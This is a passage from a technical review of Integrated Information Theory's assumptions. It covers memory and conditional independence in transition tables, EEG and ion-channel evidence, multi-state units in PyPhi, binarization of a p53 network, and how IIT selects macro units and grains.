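In *The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory*, Kleiner and Tull (2020) tried a less drastic change. They kept most of IIT 3.0 but replaced the one-step table with trajectories, which can run in discrete or continuous time.

To find how the present state of some units constrains another set of units, the targets, one sets the first group to its present state and starts the system with the remaining units in each of their possible states. For each starting point, one calculates the probabilities of the targets' states at a later time t. The average of these probabilities over all starting points, weighted equally, is the constraint at time t. In continuous time, Kleiner and Tull prefer to let t go to infinity for effects and to minus infinity for causes, where those limits exist. They also mention using a fixed interval or the initial rate of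 change. They do not consider their definitions satisfactory as a general version of IIT.

The infinite limit causes problems even for the copying pair. From state 10, the pair alternates between 10 and 01 forever, so there is no limit. If the copying is noisy, a limit exists, but the pair ends up equally likely to be in any of its four states, whatever state it started in. The present state then constrains nothing, and integrated information is zero. The same will happen in any system whose long-run probabilities don't depend on its starting state. A fixed interval avoids this, but its length still has to be chosen.

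Barrett and colleagues raise an objection that applies to every choice of t. The calculation has to predict how one part of the system will evolve when the state of another part is unknown. One can assign probabilities to the unknown part's present state, but if the system has memory, these don't determine what happens next. The two-step unit shows the difficulty even on its own, because a present value of 1 can begin either an endless run of 1s or an alternation.

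Kleiner and Tull assume that each state has a trajectory because physicists define states so that the laws of motion determine one. This is true of complete physical states, but the trajectory from a complete state doesn't depend on earlier states. Their proposal may help with continuous time, but it doesn't seem to remove the need for the Markov property.

### Evidence from EEG and ion channels

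Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages from the scalp. Researchers often simplify these recordings into sequences of microstates. A clustering algorithm finds a few typical patterns of voltage across the head, usually four, and researchers label each moment with the pattern it most resembles. This produces a discrete-time sequence with finitely many states, which is nearly what a TPM requires.

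Wiemers, Laufs and von Wegner (2023), in *Frequency Analysis of EEG Microstate Sequences in Wakefulness and NREM Sleep*, tested whether EEG microstate sequences are Markovian. They used recordings from 32 healthy young adults, first awake with their eyes closed and then in non-REM sleep, with a label every 4 milliseconds. If a sequence is Markovian, then once the present label is known, the label before it should not improve the prediction of the next. The tests rejected this for every person in wakefulness and in every stage of sleep. A model that used the last two labels was also rejected for everyone in wakefulness and the two lighter stages, and for 9 of the 19 people who reached the deepest stage.

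Two labels span only 8 milliseconds, but the memory seems to last much longer. *Information-Theoretical Analysis of EEG Microstate Sequences in Python* reports effects extending over several hundred milliseconds. At 250 labels per second, 300 milliseconds contain 75 labels. A state that included them all would have 4^75 possible values, or about 10^45, far too many for any recording to cover.

The memory may be weak, however. In *Complexity Measures for EEG Microstate Sequences*, labels from two or more steps back contributed very little to the overall structure of the sequences, and artificial sequences generated from the one-step table had almost the same complexity as the real ones. A one-step table could therefore summarize microstates well for many purposes. But the Φ calculated from it could still be far from correct, because a small change in probabilities can change which cut is the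 weakest and which units form the system. There is also more than one kind of memory to correct for. In *A Quantitative Comparison of Two Methods for Higher-Order EEG Microstate Syntax Analysis*, von Wegner, Hermann and colleagues (2026) derived estimates of two simpler measures that assume a one-step process. They note that the accuracy of these estimates depends on the amount and type of memory in the data. They could give no general figure for the error and had to check it numerically.

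These tests also can't distinguish memory in the brain from memory created by the labelling. Reducing a many-channel voltage to four labels discards a lot of information, and across studies the four patterns have accounted for 58% to 84% of the variation across the scalp. The labels also ignore polarity, so a pattern and its reverse count as the same microstate. Wiemers and colleagues cite earlier work in which an EEG dominated by a 10 Hz rhythm produced microstates that recurred at 20 Hz. Such a label doesn't specify how far through its cycle the rhythm is, just as "low" doesn't specify where the ring is.

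Ion channels provide evidence at a much smaller scale. They are proteins in a cell's membrane that open and close to let charged atoms through, and researchers can record the current through a single channel. *Differences in Gating Dynamics of BK Channels in Cellular and Mitochondrial Membranes* reviews reports of long-range correlations both in these currents and in how long channels stay open or closed. In some reports, the correlations were stronger for the closed states.

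*On the simple random-walk models of ion-channel gate dynamics reflecting long-term memory* offers an explanation for the correlations in recordings of BK channels, a type of potassium channel. The correlations are about equally strong at every fixed voltage and calcium concentration, which suggests that they come from the gate's own movement. In the proposed models, the gate moves by a random walk, and the output has only two levels, open and closed. The models reproduce the memory in the recordings by much the same mechanism as Barrett and Mediano's threshold.

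Ben-Abu, Tucker and Contera argue in *Transcending Markov* (2023) that a Markov model of a temperature-sensitive ion channel is predictive only if the channel's exact shape is known. They add that these models fail when the local temperature changes or when the channel loses energy as it opens and closes. The ion-channel evidence thus fits the defenders' view that memory is a sign of missing variables. But on this evidence, those variables are in the moving parts of individual proteins, and perhaps in their surroundings, where an EEG or a recording from a whole neuron cannot measure them.

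### Two units that jump together

A memoryless system can still fail conditional independence. Suppose two units, whatever their current state, will next be in 00 or 11, each with probability 1/2. Each unit then has a probability of 1/2 of being 1. Multiplying the units' probabilities gives 1/4 to each of the four joint states, including 01 and 10, which never occur. A table that lists only each unit's probability of being 1 would contain 0.5 and 0.5, the same as for two independent coin tosses.

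The condition applies to each present state separately, so a correlation across a whole recording does not violate it. If a copying pair is in 00 in half of a set of recordings and in 11 in the other half, its units always agree, yet each of those states determines both next values with certainty. Kleiner and Tull's formal definition is too strict here because it requires the product rule to hold for every probability distribution over present states, which would exclude the copying pair. IIT 4.0 requires the rule to hold only for each individual state.

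IIT needs the condition because it assumes that units affect one another only from one step to the next, never within a step. The procedure for cutting connections relies on this assumption. Cutting the connection from A to B means changing B's probabilities without changing A's, which is possible only if each unit has its own probabilities. If the units are coupled within a step, separate probabilities can't describe them correctly, and multiplying those probabilities removes the coupling before anyone cuts a connection.

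PyPhi's *Conditional Independence*, a page of the software's documentation, works through a similar case. Two units stay as they are if they agree. If they differ, a single coin toss decides whether both flip or neither does, so the pair goes from 10 to either 10 or 01 with probability 1/2 each. The product rule instead assigns probability 1/4 to each of the four states, which halves the ii about the effect from 0.5 to 0.25 ibits under the 2023 formula. It also gives units that differ an even chance of agreeing at each step, and once they agree they stay that way, whereas in the real system they would differ forever.

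If a user enters the full table of joint states for this pair, the program stops with an error. If the user enters only each unit's own probabilities, the program has to treat the units as independent, because those probabilities do not include the coupling. A researcher who estimates each unit's behaviour separately from a recording will therefore get a value of Φ and no warning. To check for coupling, the researcher has to return to the recording, take all the moments that share one present state, and compare the frequency of each joint next state with the product of the units' separate frequencies.

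### Hidden inputs and long time steps

PyPhi's documentation attributes this kind of coupling to a variable outside the model. In its example, a third unit, C, that is on or off at random can represent the coin toss. When A and B differ, they flip if C is on and stay the same if C is off. The present state of all three units then determines the next values of A and B, so the product rule holds again.

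Including C changes the analysis of A and B. With C fixed at on, A and B exchange values, so they are the copying pair. With C fixed at off, each unit keeps its own value, so cutting the connections between them has no effect. The table without C averages over these two cases, so it doesn't describe either one.

A common input can easily go unnoticed in brain recordings. Two neurons may receive signals from a third that nobody is recording, and two EEG electrodes can pick up the same source at the same moment because its electric field spreads through the head.

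The same coupling appears when the time step is too long, even if the model includes every unit. Suppose that A keeps its value with probability 0.9 at each millisecond and otherwise switches, and that B copies A with a delay of one millisecond. At steps of one millisecond, their next values are independent given their present state, because A's present value makes B's next value certain. If they are read only every ten milliseconds, A can switch several times between readings, with B following it. The two then agree in 90% of readings, whatever state they were in ten milliseconds before, while the product rule predicts agreement only about half the time. Functional MRI typically takes an image every second or so, which leaves far more time for neurons to affect one another between readings.

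Shortening the time step can reintroduce memory. If a signal takes five milliseconds to travel from one neuron to another, then with five-millisecond steps the second neuron's next state depends on the first neuron's present state. With one-millisecond steps, it depends on the first neuron's state several steps earlier, and the table is Markovian only if it also includes the stretches of nerve fibre that carry the signal in the meantime. If delays differ within a network, there may be no time step at which a table of neurons alone avoids both memory and simultaneous coupling.

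## Deciding how many states each unit has

Neither the Markov property nor conditional independence limits a unit to two states. Gomez and colleagues confirm that IIT's mathematics needs only a finite state space and explain that PyPhi handled only binary units because this kept the program simple and efficient.

Combining units into one unit with more states can make a table satisfy conditional independence. The two binary units that always jump together to 00 or 11 violate this condition, but treating them as a single four-state unit removes the violation, because the condition applies only between different units. However, no cut can then separate the two, so the calculation leaves out any integration between them.

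### What the software supports

PyPhi's standard format stores only one probability per unit in each row, but a unit with k states needs k − 1. Gomez and colleagues therefore went back to the full table of joint states. They also added each unit's number of states as a second input, because the table alone doesn't determine those numbers. For example, a table with 16 rows and 16 columns could describe four binary units or two units with four states each.

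PyPhi's extension to units with more than two states is a separate branch of the software. PyPhi's *Multi-valued elements* recommends the binary version to anyone who doesn't need more states, because it runs faster. Gomez and colleagues timed both on 100 binary networks of three units, which took about 32 seconds with the binary version and 72 with the extension.

PyPhi's support for units with more than two states is less clear under IIT 4.0. In July 2026, PyPhi's front page described the released version as an implementation of IIT 3.0 and a version for IIT 4.0 as still in development. Its list of features did not mention such units. In a note on new code for IIT 4.0, the contributor isacdaavid (2023) wrote that users could define networks of these units, but that several parts of the program were still written for binary ones, so "correct analyses aren't guaranteed nor tested". Recent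 studies with the IIT 4.0 code, including Tanabe's and *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026), have used only binary units.

A case that can be solved by hand is a good first test of the newer code on three-state units. If the units of a copying pair have three states each, cutting both connections reduces the probability of the next state from 1 to 1/9. The program should return a φs of log₂ 9, or 3.17 ibits, under the 2023 formula, and 0 under the 2026 revision.

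### The distance between states in IIT 3.0

Binary units made one step of IIT 3.0 easier. IIT 3.0 measures how much a cut matters by the earth mover's distance between two probability distributions, one with the connections intact and one with them cut. If each distribution is pictured as piles of earth, one on each state, the distance is the least work needed to turn one set of piles into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times how far it travels. Calculating this requires knowing how far apart any two states are.

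For binary units, IIT 3.0 uses the Hamming distance, which is the number of units that differ. The states 00 and 01 are therefore 1 apart, and 00 and 11 are 2 apart.

Barrett and Mediano argue that when units have more than two states, several distances between system states are possible, and nothing about the system gives a reason to choose one over another. They give three examples: the sum of the differences between the units' values, the square root of the sum of their squares, and the largest single difference. If two units go from (0, 0) to (1, 2), these distances are 3, 2.24 and 2. Counting the units that differ is also possible and gives 2 here, but it treats a change from 0 to 1 as equal to a change from 0 to 2.

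The choice matters even for one unit. Suppose that A copies B and that both can be 0, 1 or 2. A's present value then reveals B's previous value with certainty. If one cuts the connection, all three previous values become equally likely. In IIT 3.0, the φ of this cause is the work needed to turn one distribution into the other. Two-thirds of the probability has to move, and the work depends on how far:

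| Previous value of B | φ if all different values are 1 apart | φ if the distance is the numerical difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1 |

With the numerical difference, the middle value scores lower than the other two, although A copies all three equally well. The labels also determine which state is in the middle. If 0, 1 and 2 stand for silent, slow firing and bursting, swapping the labels of the last two gives bursting the lower score. For a binary unit, both distances give 0.5 whichever state is labeled 1.

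PyPhi's extension does not support the earth mover's distance, so it cannot compute the original IIT 3.0 value for units with three or more states.

Barrett and Mediano also object that the earth mover's distance is only one of many ways to compare probability distributions. They cite simulations in which related measures behaved very differently depending on such choices, even in small systems.

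### What the intrinsic difference changes

IIT 4.0 replaces the earth mover's distance with the intrinsic difference, p × log₂(p/q), where p and q are two probabilities of the same state, for example with and without a cut. The ii and φs values above come from this formula. It contains no distance between states, so relabelling them doesn't change the result. When A copies a three-valued B, the ii is log₂ 3, or 1.58 ibits, for all three values.

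The formula also ignores any order among the states. A unit that narrowly misses the specified level counts the same as one that misses it by a long way. This seems reasonable for a neuron that can be silent, firing slowly or bursting, since those states may not lie on one scale, but less so for a protein concentration divided into twenty levels.

Barrett and Mediano expected the problem of distances to be harder to solve than the problems of infinite state spaces and memory. They thought any observer-independent theory would need a distance between configurations to compare a system with its parts. IIT 4.0 makes that comparison without such a distance, so this half of their objection no longer applies.

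The other half, about the choice of measure, still holds, but less strongly. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* argues that the intrinsic difference is "uniquely consistent with IIT's postulates". This is a reason for the choice only if one accepts the postulates and the way the theory turns them into mathematical requirements. Someone also still has to decide what the states are. Barrett and colleagues give the example of choosing between recording whether a neuron fires an action potential and counting the action potentials in a group of neurons.

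Binary units still simplify one step in IIT 4.0, which divides each cut's loss by the largest loss it could cause. Severing one connection can lose at most log₂ k ibits, where k is the number of states of the sending unit, because the noise that replaces the input still takes the true value with probability 1/k. The maximum is 1 ibit for a binary sender and 1.58 ibits for one with three states. In a binary network, the divisor is therefore the number of connections severed, and *The price of knowing how a network computes* calculates it this way. In a network that mixes binary and three-state units, this count would be too small for some cuts, and a program that used it could choose the wrong cut as the weakest.

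### More states and more units in random networks

Gomez and colleagues used their extension to test how Φ changes with the number of states. They compared ten classes of network, each containing 1,000 deterministic networks with random rules. For each network, they calculated Φ in one randomly chosen state, using the whole network rather than searching for the subset with the highest Φ.

They kept IIT 3.0's general approach of measuring how much of the cause–effect structure a cut destroys, but used an early form of the intrinsic difference and left out relations, so their Φ doesn't exactly match either published version. Their values can be compared with one another, but not with a Φ from the 2023 formulas.

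For a fixed number of units, average Φ was higher when each unit had more states. This was true for two units with three, four and eight states, and for three units with two, three and four. Average Φ also rose with the number of units when the number of states per unit was fixed, but individual distinctions had a lower φ on average. Gomez and colleagues suggest that this is because larger networks have more distinctions that involve several units, and the φ of these distinctions measures only what their parts don't already specify.

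| Units | Joint states | Average number of distinctions | Maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two with 3 states | 9 | 2.71 | 3 |
| Two with 4 states | 16 | 2.91 | 3 |
| Two with 8 states | 64 | 3.00 | 3 |
| Three with 2 states | 8 | 5.35 | 7 |
| Three with 3 states | 27 | 7.00 | 7 |
| Three with 4 states | 64 | 7.00 | 7 |
| Four with 2 states | 16 | 13.81 | 15 |
| Four with 2, 2, 3 and 5 states | 60 | 14.95 | 15 |

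A system of n units can have at most 2^n − 1 concepts, one for each nonempty subset of units, so giving the units more states cannot raise this maximum. This helps explain why Φ did not always increase with the size of the state space. Three three-state units did not have a higher Φ than four binary units, although they have 27 joint states and the binary units have only 16.

Some of the classes shared the same transition tables. Gomez and colleagues read each 16-by-16 table once as four binary units and once as two four-state units. A deterministic table satisfies conditional independence under either reading, because each present state determines every unit's next state. The two Φ values were correlated across networks but typically differed. The correlation was stronger between three four-state units and two eight-state units, where the number of units differs by only one. Two researchers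 can therefore report different Φ values for the same transition table if they divide the system into units differently.

These averages come from random rules, in which a unit's extra states usually affect something. Gomez and colleagues left modular and grid-like networks for future work. They also found a case in which an extra state lowers integrated information.

In that case, each of three neurons fires if at least one of the others has just fired, unless it has just fired itself. A neuron that fires has a 20% chance of producing two spikes instead of one, but the others respond the same way to one spike as to two. Counting 0, 1 and 2 spikes as separate states gave lower integrated information than recording only whether a neuron fired, both on average and in the state where the first two neurons have fired and the third has not.

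This follows from the 2023 formula. From that state, only the third neuron fires next. In the binary description, this outcome is certain and only one of the eight present states leads to it, so ii about the effect is log₂ 8, or 3 ibits. With three states per neuron, the most likely outcome is a single spike from the third neuron, with probability 0.8. Four of the 27 present states can lead to it, each with the same probability, so ii is 0.8 × log₂(27/4), or 2.20 ibits. The larger state space raises the capacity for information, but here the split between one and two spikes lowers ii by more.

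### A protein network with one three-state unit

Gomez and colleagues also examined the effect of converting a known model to binary units. Their example is a model of p53, a protein that suppresses tumours, and Mdm2, the main protein that inhibits p53. The model has three units. P is the level of p53 and can be 0, 1 or 2. Mc and Mn are binary and represent Mdm2 in the cytoplasm and in the nucleus.

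The network has 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 joint states, each with one successor. The table gives the next state in the order P, Mc, Mn:

| Present Mc, Mn | Next state if P = 0 | Next state if P = 1 | Next state if P = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 201 | 200 | 210 |
| 1, 0 | 201 | 201 | 211 |
| 0, 1 | 001 | 000 | 010 |
| 1, 1 | 001 | 001 | 011 |

Nuclear Mdm2 drives p53 to 0, and its absence lets p53 rise to 2. Level 1 of p53 is enough to switch off nuclear Mdm2 if there is no cytoplasmic Mdm2, but only level 2 switches on cytoplasmic Mdm2. p53 has three states because it acts on the two forms of Mdm2 at different thresholds.

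The standard translation, the Van Ham method, gives each threshold its own binary unit. P1 is on when p53 is at level 1 or above, and P2 is on when it is at level 2. The translated model has four binary units and 16 joint states. But in four of those states P2 is on and P1 is off, which would mean p53 had passed the second threshold without passing the first. The original model has no counterpart for these states, so the translation specifies only 12 of the 16 rows.

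A biologist who follows the network from a realistic starting point can ignore the missing rows because the network never reaches them, but IIT requires them because it weights all states equally. If the network stays deterministic, each of the four missing rows could lead to any of 16 states, giving 16⁴ = 65,536 possible completions. Different completions can add different causal connections between the units, and the original model doesn't determine which completion is right.

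Two later methods do produce complete tables. Fauré and Kaji's method treats P1 and P2 as interchangeable, so the level of p53 is the number of them that are on. It fills the four gaps accordingly and leaves the other twelve rows unchanged. Tonello's method fills the gaps in the same way here but also changes four of the original rows. In those rows p53 would jump between 0 and 2, and Tonello's method makes it pass through level 1 first. This change creates extra dependencies between P1 and P2.

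Gomez and colleagues compared the results in the state 001, where p53 is absent and nuclear Mdm2 is present, and which the network never leaves once it arrives. PyPhi's worked example gives the original model a Φ of 0.439. Both binary versions differ from the original in Φ and in cause–effect structure. In the original and in the Fauré–Kaji version, only single units specify distinctions. In Tonello's version, groups of units also specify many distinctions, and Φ is higher.

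A hand calculation with the 2023 formula shows that the added rows alone can change a result. In the original, three of the 12 states lead to 001, so each possible cause has a probability of 1/3. The chance of reaching 001 is 1/4, and ii about the cause is 1/3 × log₂ 4, or 0.67 ibits. In both binary versions, four of the 16 states, including one that p53 cannot be in, lead to the corresponding state. The chance of reaching that state is still 1/4, but each possible cause now has a probability of 1/4, so ii falls to 0.5 ibits.

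This is only one network in one state, so Gomez and colleagues also generated three sets of 100 random systems and translated each system with both methods. The systems followed rules like those of the p53 model, under which a unit keeps its level, rises to its maximum or falls to zero. The correlation between the original Φ and the Fauré–Kaji Φ was 0.56, 0.35 and 0.29 in the three sets. For Tonello's method it was 0.24, 0.18 and 0.15, and only the 0.24 was statistically significant. Even a correlation of 0.56 accounts for less than a third of the variation. Some systems with a Φ of zero became binary systems with a positive Φ, and vice versa.

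Tonello's method was designed to preserve the network's feedback cycles and stable states when components change one step at a time, and the comparison doesn't count against it for that use. An advantage of the Fauré–Kaji translation is that grouping P1 and P2 back into a single unit recovers the original exactly, but the translation works only for rules of the kind just described.

For other rules, Gomez and colleagues conjecture that a binary version can always be built if its transitions may be random. When the original unit moves to level 1, its two binary replacements would move to 01 or 10 with equal probability. But the replacements would then violate conditional independence, like the two units that jump together, so IIT could analyse the binary version only if that version also included a unit for the random choice.

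### When to keep the extra states

Two states of a unit should stay separate if the unit itself or the rest of the network responds differently to them. Comparing their rows in the table, with the other units held fixed, shows whether this is so. In the three-neuron example, the rows for one spike and two spikes are identical, so merging them loses no information about what happens next. In the p53 network, levels 1 and 2 lead to different next states in every case, and levels 0 and 1 do so whenever Mc is 0. Any single threshold would therefore merge two levels that have different effects, and it could also make the next recorded state depend on states before the current one.

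Merging states with identical rows preserves predictions but can still change Φ, as it did for the three neurons. Papers should therefore report the number of states per unit alongside Φ. If the system was converted to binary units, they should also report the conversion method, since two methods gave different Φ values for the same p53 model.

Extra states make the table grow quickly. A network of n units with k states each has k^n joint states, and the full table has the square of that number of entries. The per-unit format is much smaller, because it stores only k − 1 probabilities for each unit in each row. For ten units:

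| States per unit | Joint states | Entries in the full table | Entries in a per-unit format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,024 | about 1 million | 10,240 |
| 3 | 59,049 | about 3.5 billion | about 1.2 million |
| 4 | 1,048,576 | about 1.1 trillion | about 31 million |

Replacing each many-valued unit with several binary ones usually doesn't reduce the computation needed. Five four-state units and ten binary units both have 1,024 joint states, but the first system has 31 subsets to examine for distinctions and the second has 1,023. The number of cuts also depends on the number of units. *The price of knowing how a network computes* reports 150 cuts for four units and 1,061 for five, so splitting one unit of a four-unit network into two makes the search about seven times as long. Gomez and colleagues put the practical limit at about 10 to 12 units, and note that their extension can handle larger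 state spaces than the binary version with the same number of units.

For a physical system, the experiments needed to fill the table may limit the analysis more than the computation does. If each row takes 100 trials, five binary units need 3,200 trials and five three-state units need 24,300.

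## Choosing the units, the states and the time step

Φ depends on what counts as a unit, which states each unit has and how long a time step lasts, so an analyst free to choose these could change Φ without changing the system. IIT calls each combination of these choices a grain and removes this freedom by requiring the grain with the highest φs for that system. It derives this rule from the axiom that every experience is definite.

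The rule matters because it does not always select the finest grain. In 2013, Erik Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi used a related measure called effective information and found small networks whose groups of units had more causal power than the units themselves. Hoel, Marshall and others later extended the result to integrated information.

### How larger units are built

*Intrinsic units* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2026) gives the current procedure. It starts with the complete TPM of the micro units, which are the smallest units that anyone can observe and manipulate. A macro unit is a group of micro units, together with a mapping that turns the states of the group into a single 0 or 1.

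One kind of mapping, coarse-graining, counts how many members of the group are on. Another, black-boxing, uses the state of one or more chosen members, such as an output unit, and treats the rest as internal parts. Black-boxing is better suited to systems such as cells, whose parts do different jobs, because averaging would hide those differences.

The mapping can also cover several time steps. If a macro unit's state depends on the last eight micro updates, its time step is eight times as long. The window slides forward with each micro update, so the state can still change at every one. Longer steps never increase a single unit's ii, because its noise accumulates. A unit that keeps its state with probability 0.9 has an ii of 0.76 ibits over one step. After two steps, it is in its original state with probability 0.82, and ii falls to 0.59 ibits.

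A group qualifies as a unit only if its members, analysed as a system, have a higher φs than any smaller system one could build from them. Without this condition, one could create a unit out of parts that don't interact. Marshall and colleagues illustrate this with units that each have a φs of 0.024. Two unconnected units have a φs of 0 as a pair. A very weak connection raises this to 0.005, which is still less than either unit has alone, so the pair is not a valid unit. With a strong connection, the pair is valid. Its φs need not exceed that of larger systems that contain it, since the pair only has to be a part of the conscious system.

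Macro units cannot share members. If one macro unit affects another only through a third, the procedure replaces that indirect path with noise so that it doesn't count the third unit's members twice. It then computes the probabilities of sequences of micro states, accounts for the units outside the system, and converts the result into a TPM for the macro units. To put a macro unit into a given state, the procedure puts the unit's members through every sequence of micro states that maps to that state, weighting the sequences equally.

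### A pair that scores higher as one unit

The smallest published example has two units, A and B, both off. Each behaves roughly like an AND gate that takes its own state and its neighbour's as inputs:

| Present state (AB) | A on next | B on next | Both on next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 01 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.0030 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.0030 |
| 11 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9025 |

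Treated as two units, the pair has a φs of only 0.005. With B off, A has a 0.95 probability of staying off, and if B were on, the probability would be 0.94. Cutting the connection from B to A replaces B's input with noise, which gives 0.945, so the cut barely changes the probability. But each unit by itself has a φs of 0, which is lower than the pair's, so the pair passes the test for a macro unit.

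There are 14 ways to map the pair's four states to 0 and 1 that use both values. The best one makes the macro unit, α, equal to 1 only when A and B are both on. The other three micro states count as α = 0. Averaging their rows gives a probability of 0.0028 that α turns on, so α stays at 0 with probability 0.9972. When α is 1, it goes to 0 with probability 0.0975. The chance probability that α is 0 is the average of 0.9972 and 0.0975, which is 0.5473.

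A single unit cannot be cut, so its φs is simply the smaller of its two ii values. The cause side is smaller here. If α is 0 now, the probability that it was 0 before is 0.9972 ÷ (0.9972 + 0.0975), or 0.911, and

φs = 0.911 × log₂(0.9972 ÷ 0.5473) = 0.788 ibits

The macro unit scores more than 150 times as high as the pair. Part of the gain comes from the uniform prior, which applies to whichever states the chosen grain has. The state 11 has a weight of 1/4 at the micro grain, but at the macro grain the same state is α = 1 and has a weight of 1/2. Changing the grain therefore changes the prior probabilities as well as grouping the states. If the four micro states kept equal weights, α would score about 0.36, which is still higher than the pair's score.

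Marshall and colleagues also analysed two larger networks:

| Network | Highest φs with micro units | Macro units | φs with macro units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two units | 0.005 | One pair, on if both members are on | 0.788 |
| Four units | 0.044 | Two pairs, each on if both members are on | 1.004 |
| Eight units | 0.135 | Two black boxes of four units, over two time steps | 1.118 |

In the four-unit network, each unit turns on mainly when both units in the other pair are on. The state of a single unit is therefore a poor predictor of what happens next, while each pair comes close to copying the other.

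These values use the 2023 formula. Mayner and colleagues recalculated the two-unit example with their revised φs, which penalises predictability, and varied the probability p that a unit turns on when both are off. They found that the macro unit wins only when p is between 0.096 and 0.5. In the original example p is 0.05, so the micro units win. The macro unit is now almost certain to stay at 0, and its φs drops to −log₂ 0.9972, or about 0.004, just below the pair's 0.005. (Working the published formulas by hand puts the crossing point lower, near 0.056, but the winner at 0.05 is the same.)

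The four-unit result reverses too. Its two macro units both stay at 0 with probability 0.986, which limits their revised φs to about 0.020, while the best micro system's φs is still 0.044. A different mapping might give the macro units a higher value. Still, the two papers, which appeared eleven days apart in April 2026 and share two authors, reach different conclusions about which units are the real ones in the same small network.

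### Why the units might have to be binary after all

Marshall and colleagues treat binary units as a requirement rather than a convention. They argue that a micro unit must have exactly two states, "this way" and "not this way", because a third would require some internal mechanism to distinguish the states, and the unit would then not be the smallest one.

For macro units, the argument is that a unit with four states could get its causal power from interactions among its members, which a cut between macro units doesn't sever. The calculation would then attribute to the macro grain power that belongs to the micro grain. Marshall and colleagues add that if the number of states were unlimited, an unlimited amount of causal power could be hidden inside one unit.

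The worry about cuts seems reasonable. The argument about micro units is weaker, because it assumes that anything with three states must have parts. Physics has apparent counterexamples, such as the W boson, which has three possible spin states along a given direction and, as far as anyone knows, no parts.

On the 2026 account, then, the units that make up a conscious system must be binary, even though the formulas for Φ do not require it. φs could be calculated for the three-level model of p53, but its p53 unit could not be an intrinsic unit, which IIT now defines as one that exists as a unit for the system itself. Marshall and colleagues accept that an experimenter may still learn important things from descriptions with more than two states.

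So if a neuron or a group of neurons is an intrinsic unit, a change in its firing that leaves its binary state the same should make no difference to the person's experience, even if it affects the rest of the brain. Marshall and colleagues suggest that if the units are minicolumns, narrow columns of neurons in the cortex, the time step might be about 30 milliseconds. That roughly matches the interval below which people perceive two separate stimuli as simultaneous. But a test would need an independent way to identify the units and their mapping. Otherwise, one could explain any change in firing that a person fails to notice by saying it did not cross the boundary between states.

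A single time step may also not be enough. Barrett and colleagues cite an argument by Singhal, Mudumba and Srinivasan that experience is nested in time, with shorter episodes inside longer ones, and that one preferred timescale cannot capture this.

### The assumption of smallest units

*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* starts the search over grains from the smallest units. It assumes that such units exist and calls this assumption atomism, or operational reductionism. These "atoms" are units of causal power and need not be chemical atoms or particles. The defenders' answer about memory also depends on this assumption.

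Marshall and colleagues hold that the TPM of the micro units is the physical universe, with no mass, charge or spin underneath it. They also say that IIT does not require space and time to be fundamental, so they speak of grouping "over units" and "over updates" rather than over space and time.

Atomism is much more important than its place in a list of methodological guidelines suggests, because a researcher who starts from neurons has not compared them with anything smaller, and a finer grain might have a higher φs. The researcher also cannot check that a neuron is a valid unit without knowing the φs of its parts. Finally, the researcher should derive the neurons' TPM from the TPM of their parts, averaging with equal weights, and the result may differ from the TPM an experimenter would measure.

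The procedure also assumes that the micro level consists of finitely many two-state units and meets all of IIT 4.0's other conditions, including discrete steps and conditional independence. Most of the objections to the rule are problems of calculation if the world has such a level, but objections to the theory itself if it doesn't.

### Objections to the search

IIT requires finding the maximum over every way of grouping a system's parts in space, time and state. Barrett and colleagues object that nobody has done this for a real physical system, where even a neuron divides into smaller and smaller structures, down to particles. *Intrinsic units* does contain a method, which builds candidate units step by step and tests each one, so their further claim that nobody has ever investigated how to do the search goes too far. But the method starts from a complete micro TPM, and the number of candidates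 grows very quickly. A macro unit built directly from m binary members over t time steps has 2^(2^(mt)) − 2 possible mappings, which is 14 for two members over one step and about 10^77 for four members over two steps, as in the eight-unit network above.

Marshall and colleagues did not search all of these either. For the four-unit and eight-unit networks, they picked a promising mapping and showed that it gave more integrated information than any micro system. This proves that the maximum is at some macro grain, but doesn't identify which one. Building large units from medium-sized ones shortens the list of mappings considerably, and they expect many real systems to have such a hierarchy. For brains, they say their principles can serve at most as "heuristic guidance".

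This is a practical difficulty. Barrett and Mediano concede that a physical system might have a definite maximum even though no observer could ever calculate it. Because of this difficulty, however, no published Φ comes from a demonstrated maximum over the grains of a real system. Picking the time window that gives the highest value calculated from recordings is a much more limited search.

The rule may also be the wrong one. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) defends a rival view, that consciousness depends on a system's intrinsic computational organization. It agrees that the grain must be a property of the system itself, but it lists effective information and the mechanisms that interventions reveal as alternative criteria, and treats the choice between them as open. The grain that maximizes a system's φs could differ from the grain that maximizes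 its effective information.

### Memory and missing upper limits

Barrett and colleagues' objection that a single grain with memory leaves the maximum undefined is more serious in form, but the procedure in *Intrinsic units* largely answers it for systems that have a memoryless micro level. For example, the four-state ring's record acquires a memory when a threshold reduces it to "low" and "high". To set a macro unit with this mapping to low, one sets the ring to 0 half the time and to 1 half the time, and the next reading is then low with probability 1/2. The macro TPM is therefore well-defined, and its ii is 0, which is lower than that of finer grains.

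The drawback is that the macro TPM no longer describes how the macro unit behaves over time, since the real sequence is perfectly predictable. IIT's defenders can accept this because they want to measure the unit's causal power, not forecast its behavior. The thresholded random walk remains a counterexample only if its position is unbounded, and finitely many binary units cannot encode an unbounded position.

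None of this helps someone who has only recordings of neurons, because the equal weights apply to states of the neurons' smallest parts, which nobody has recorded. That person still has no TPM for a grain with memory, even if one exists in principle.

The two-state rule also weakens Barrett and colleagues' objection that integrated information may not stay bounded as states become finer, because one can no longer give a unit more states. With a finite set of binary micro units, the integrated information lost to a cut is at most the number of possible connections the cut severs. There are never more macro units than micro units, so the number of micro units limits integrated information at every grain.

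Two gaps remain. First, macro time steps can be arbitrarily long, so there are infinitely many grains, and the values could in principle approach a limit that no grain reaches. Second, the upper bound depends on the number of micro units. If matter has no smallest units, that number is unlimited, and the proof that Barrett and colleagues ask for is still missing.

### Physics without smallest units

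The best-confirmed theories in physics give little support to the idea of smallest units. Barrett and colleagues note that general relativity, Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism and the standard model of particle physics all describe continuous fields that change in continuous time. A field has a value at every point in space, so a tiny region contains infinitely many variables. Barrett and colleagues allow that space and time might be discrete at the Planck scale, which is far too small to observe, but say that IIT does not base its discrete units on any such claim about quantum physics.

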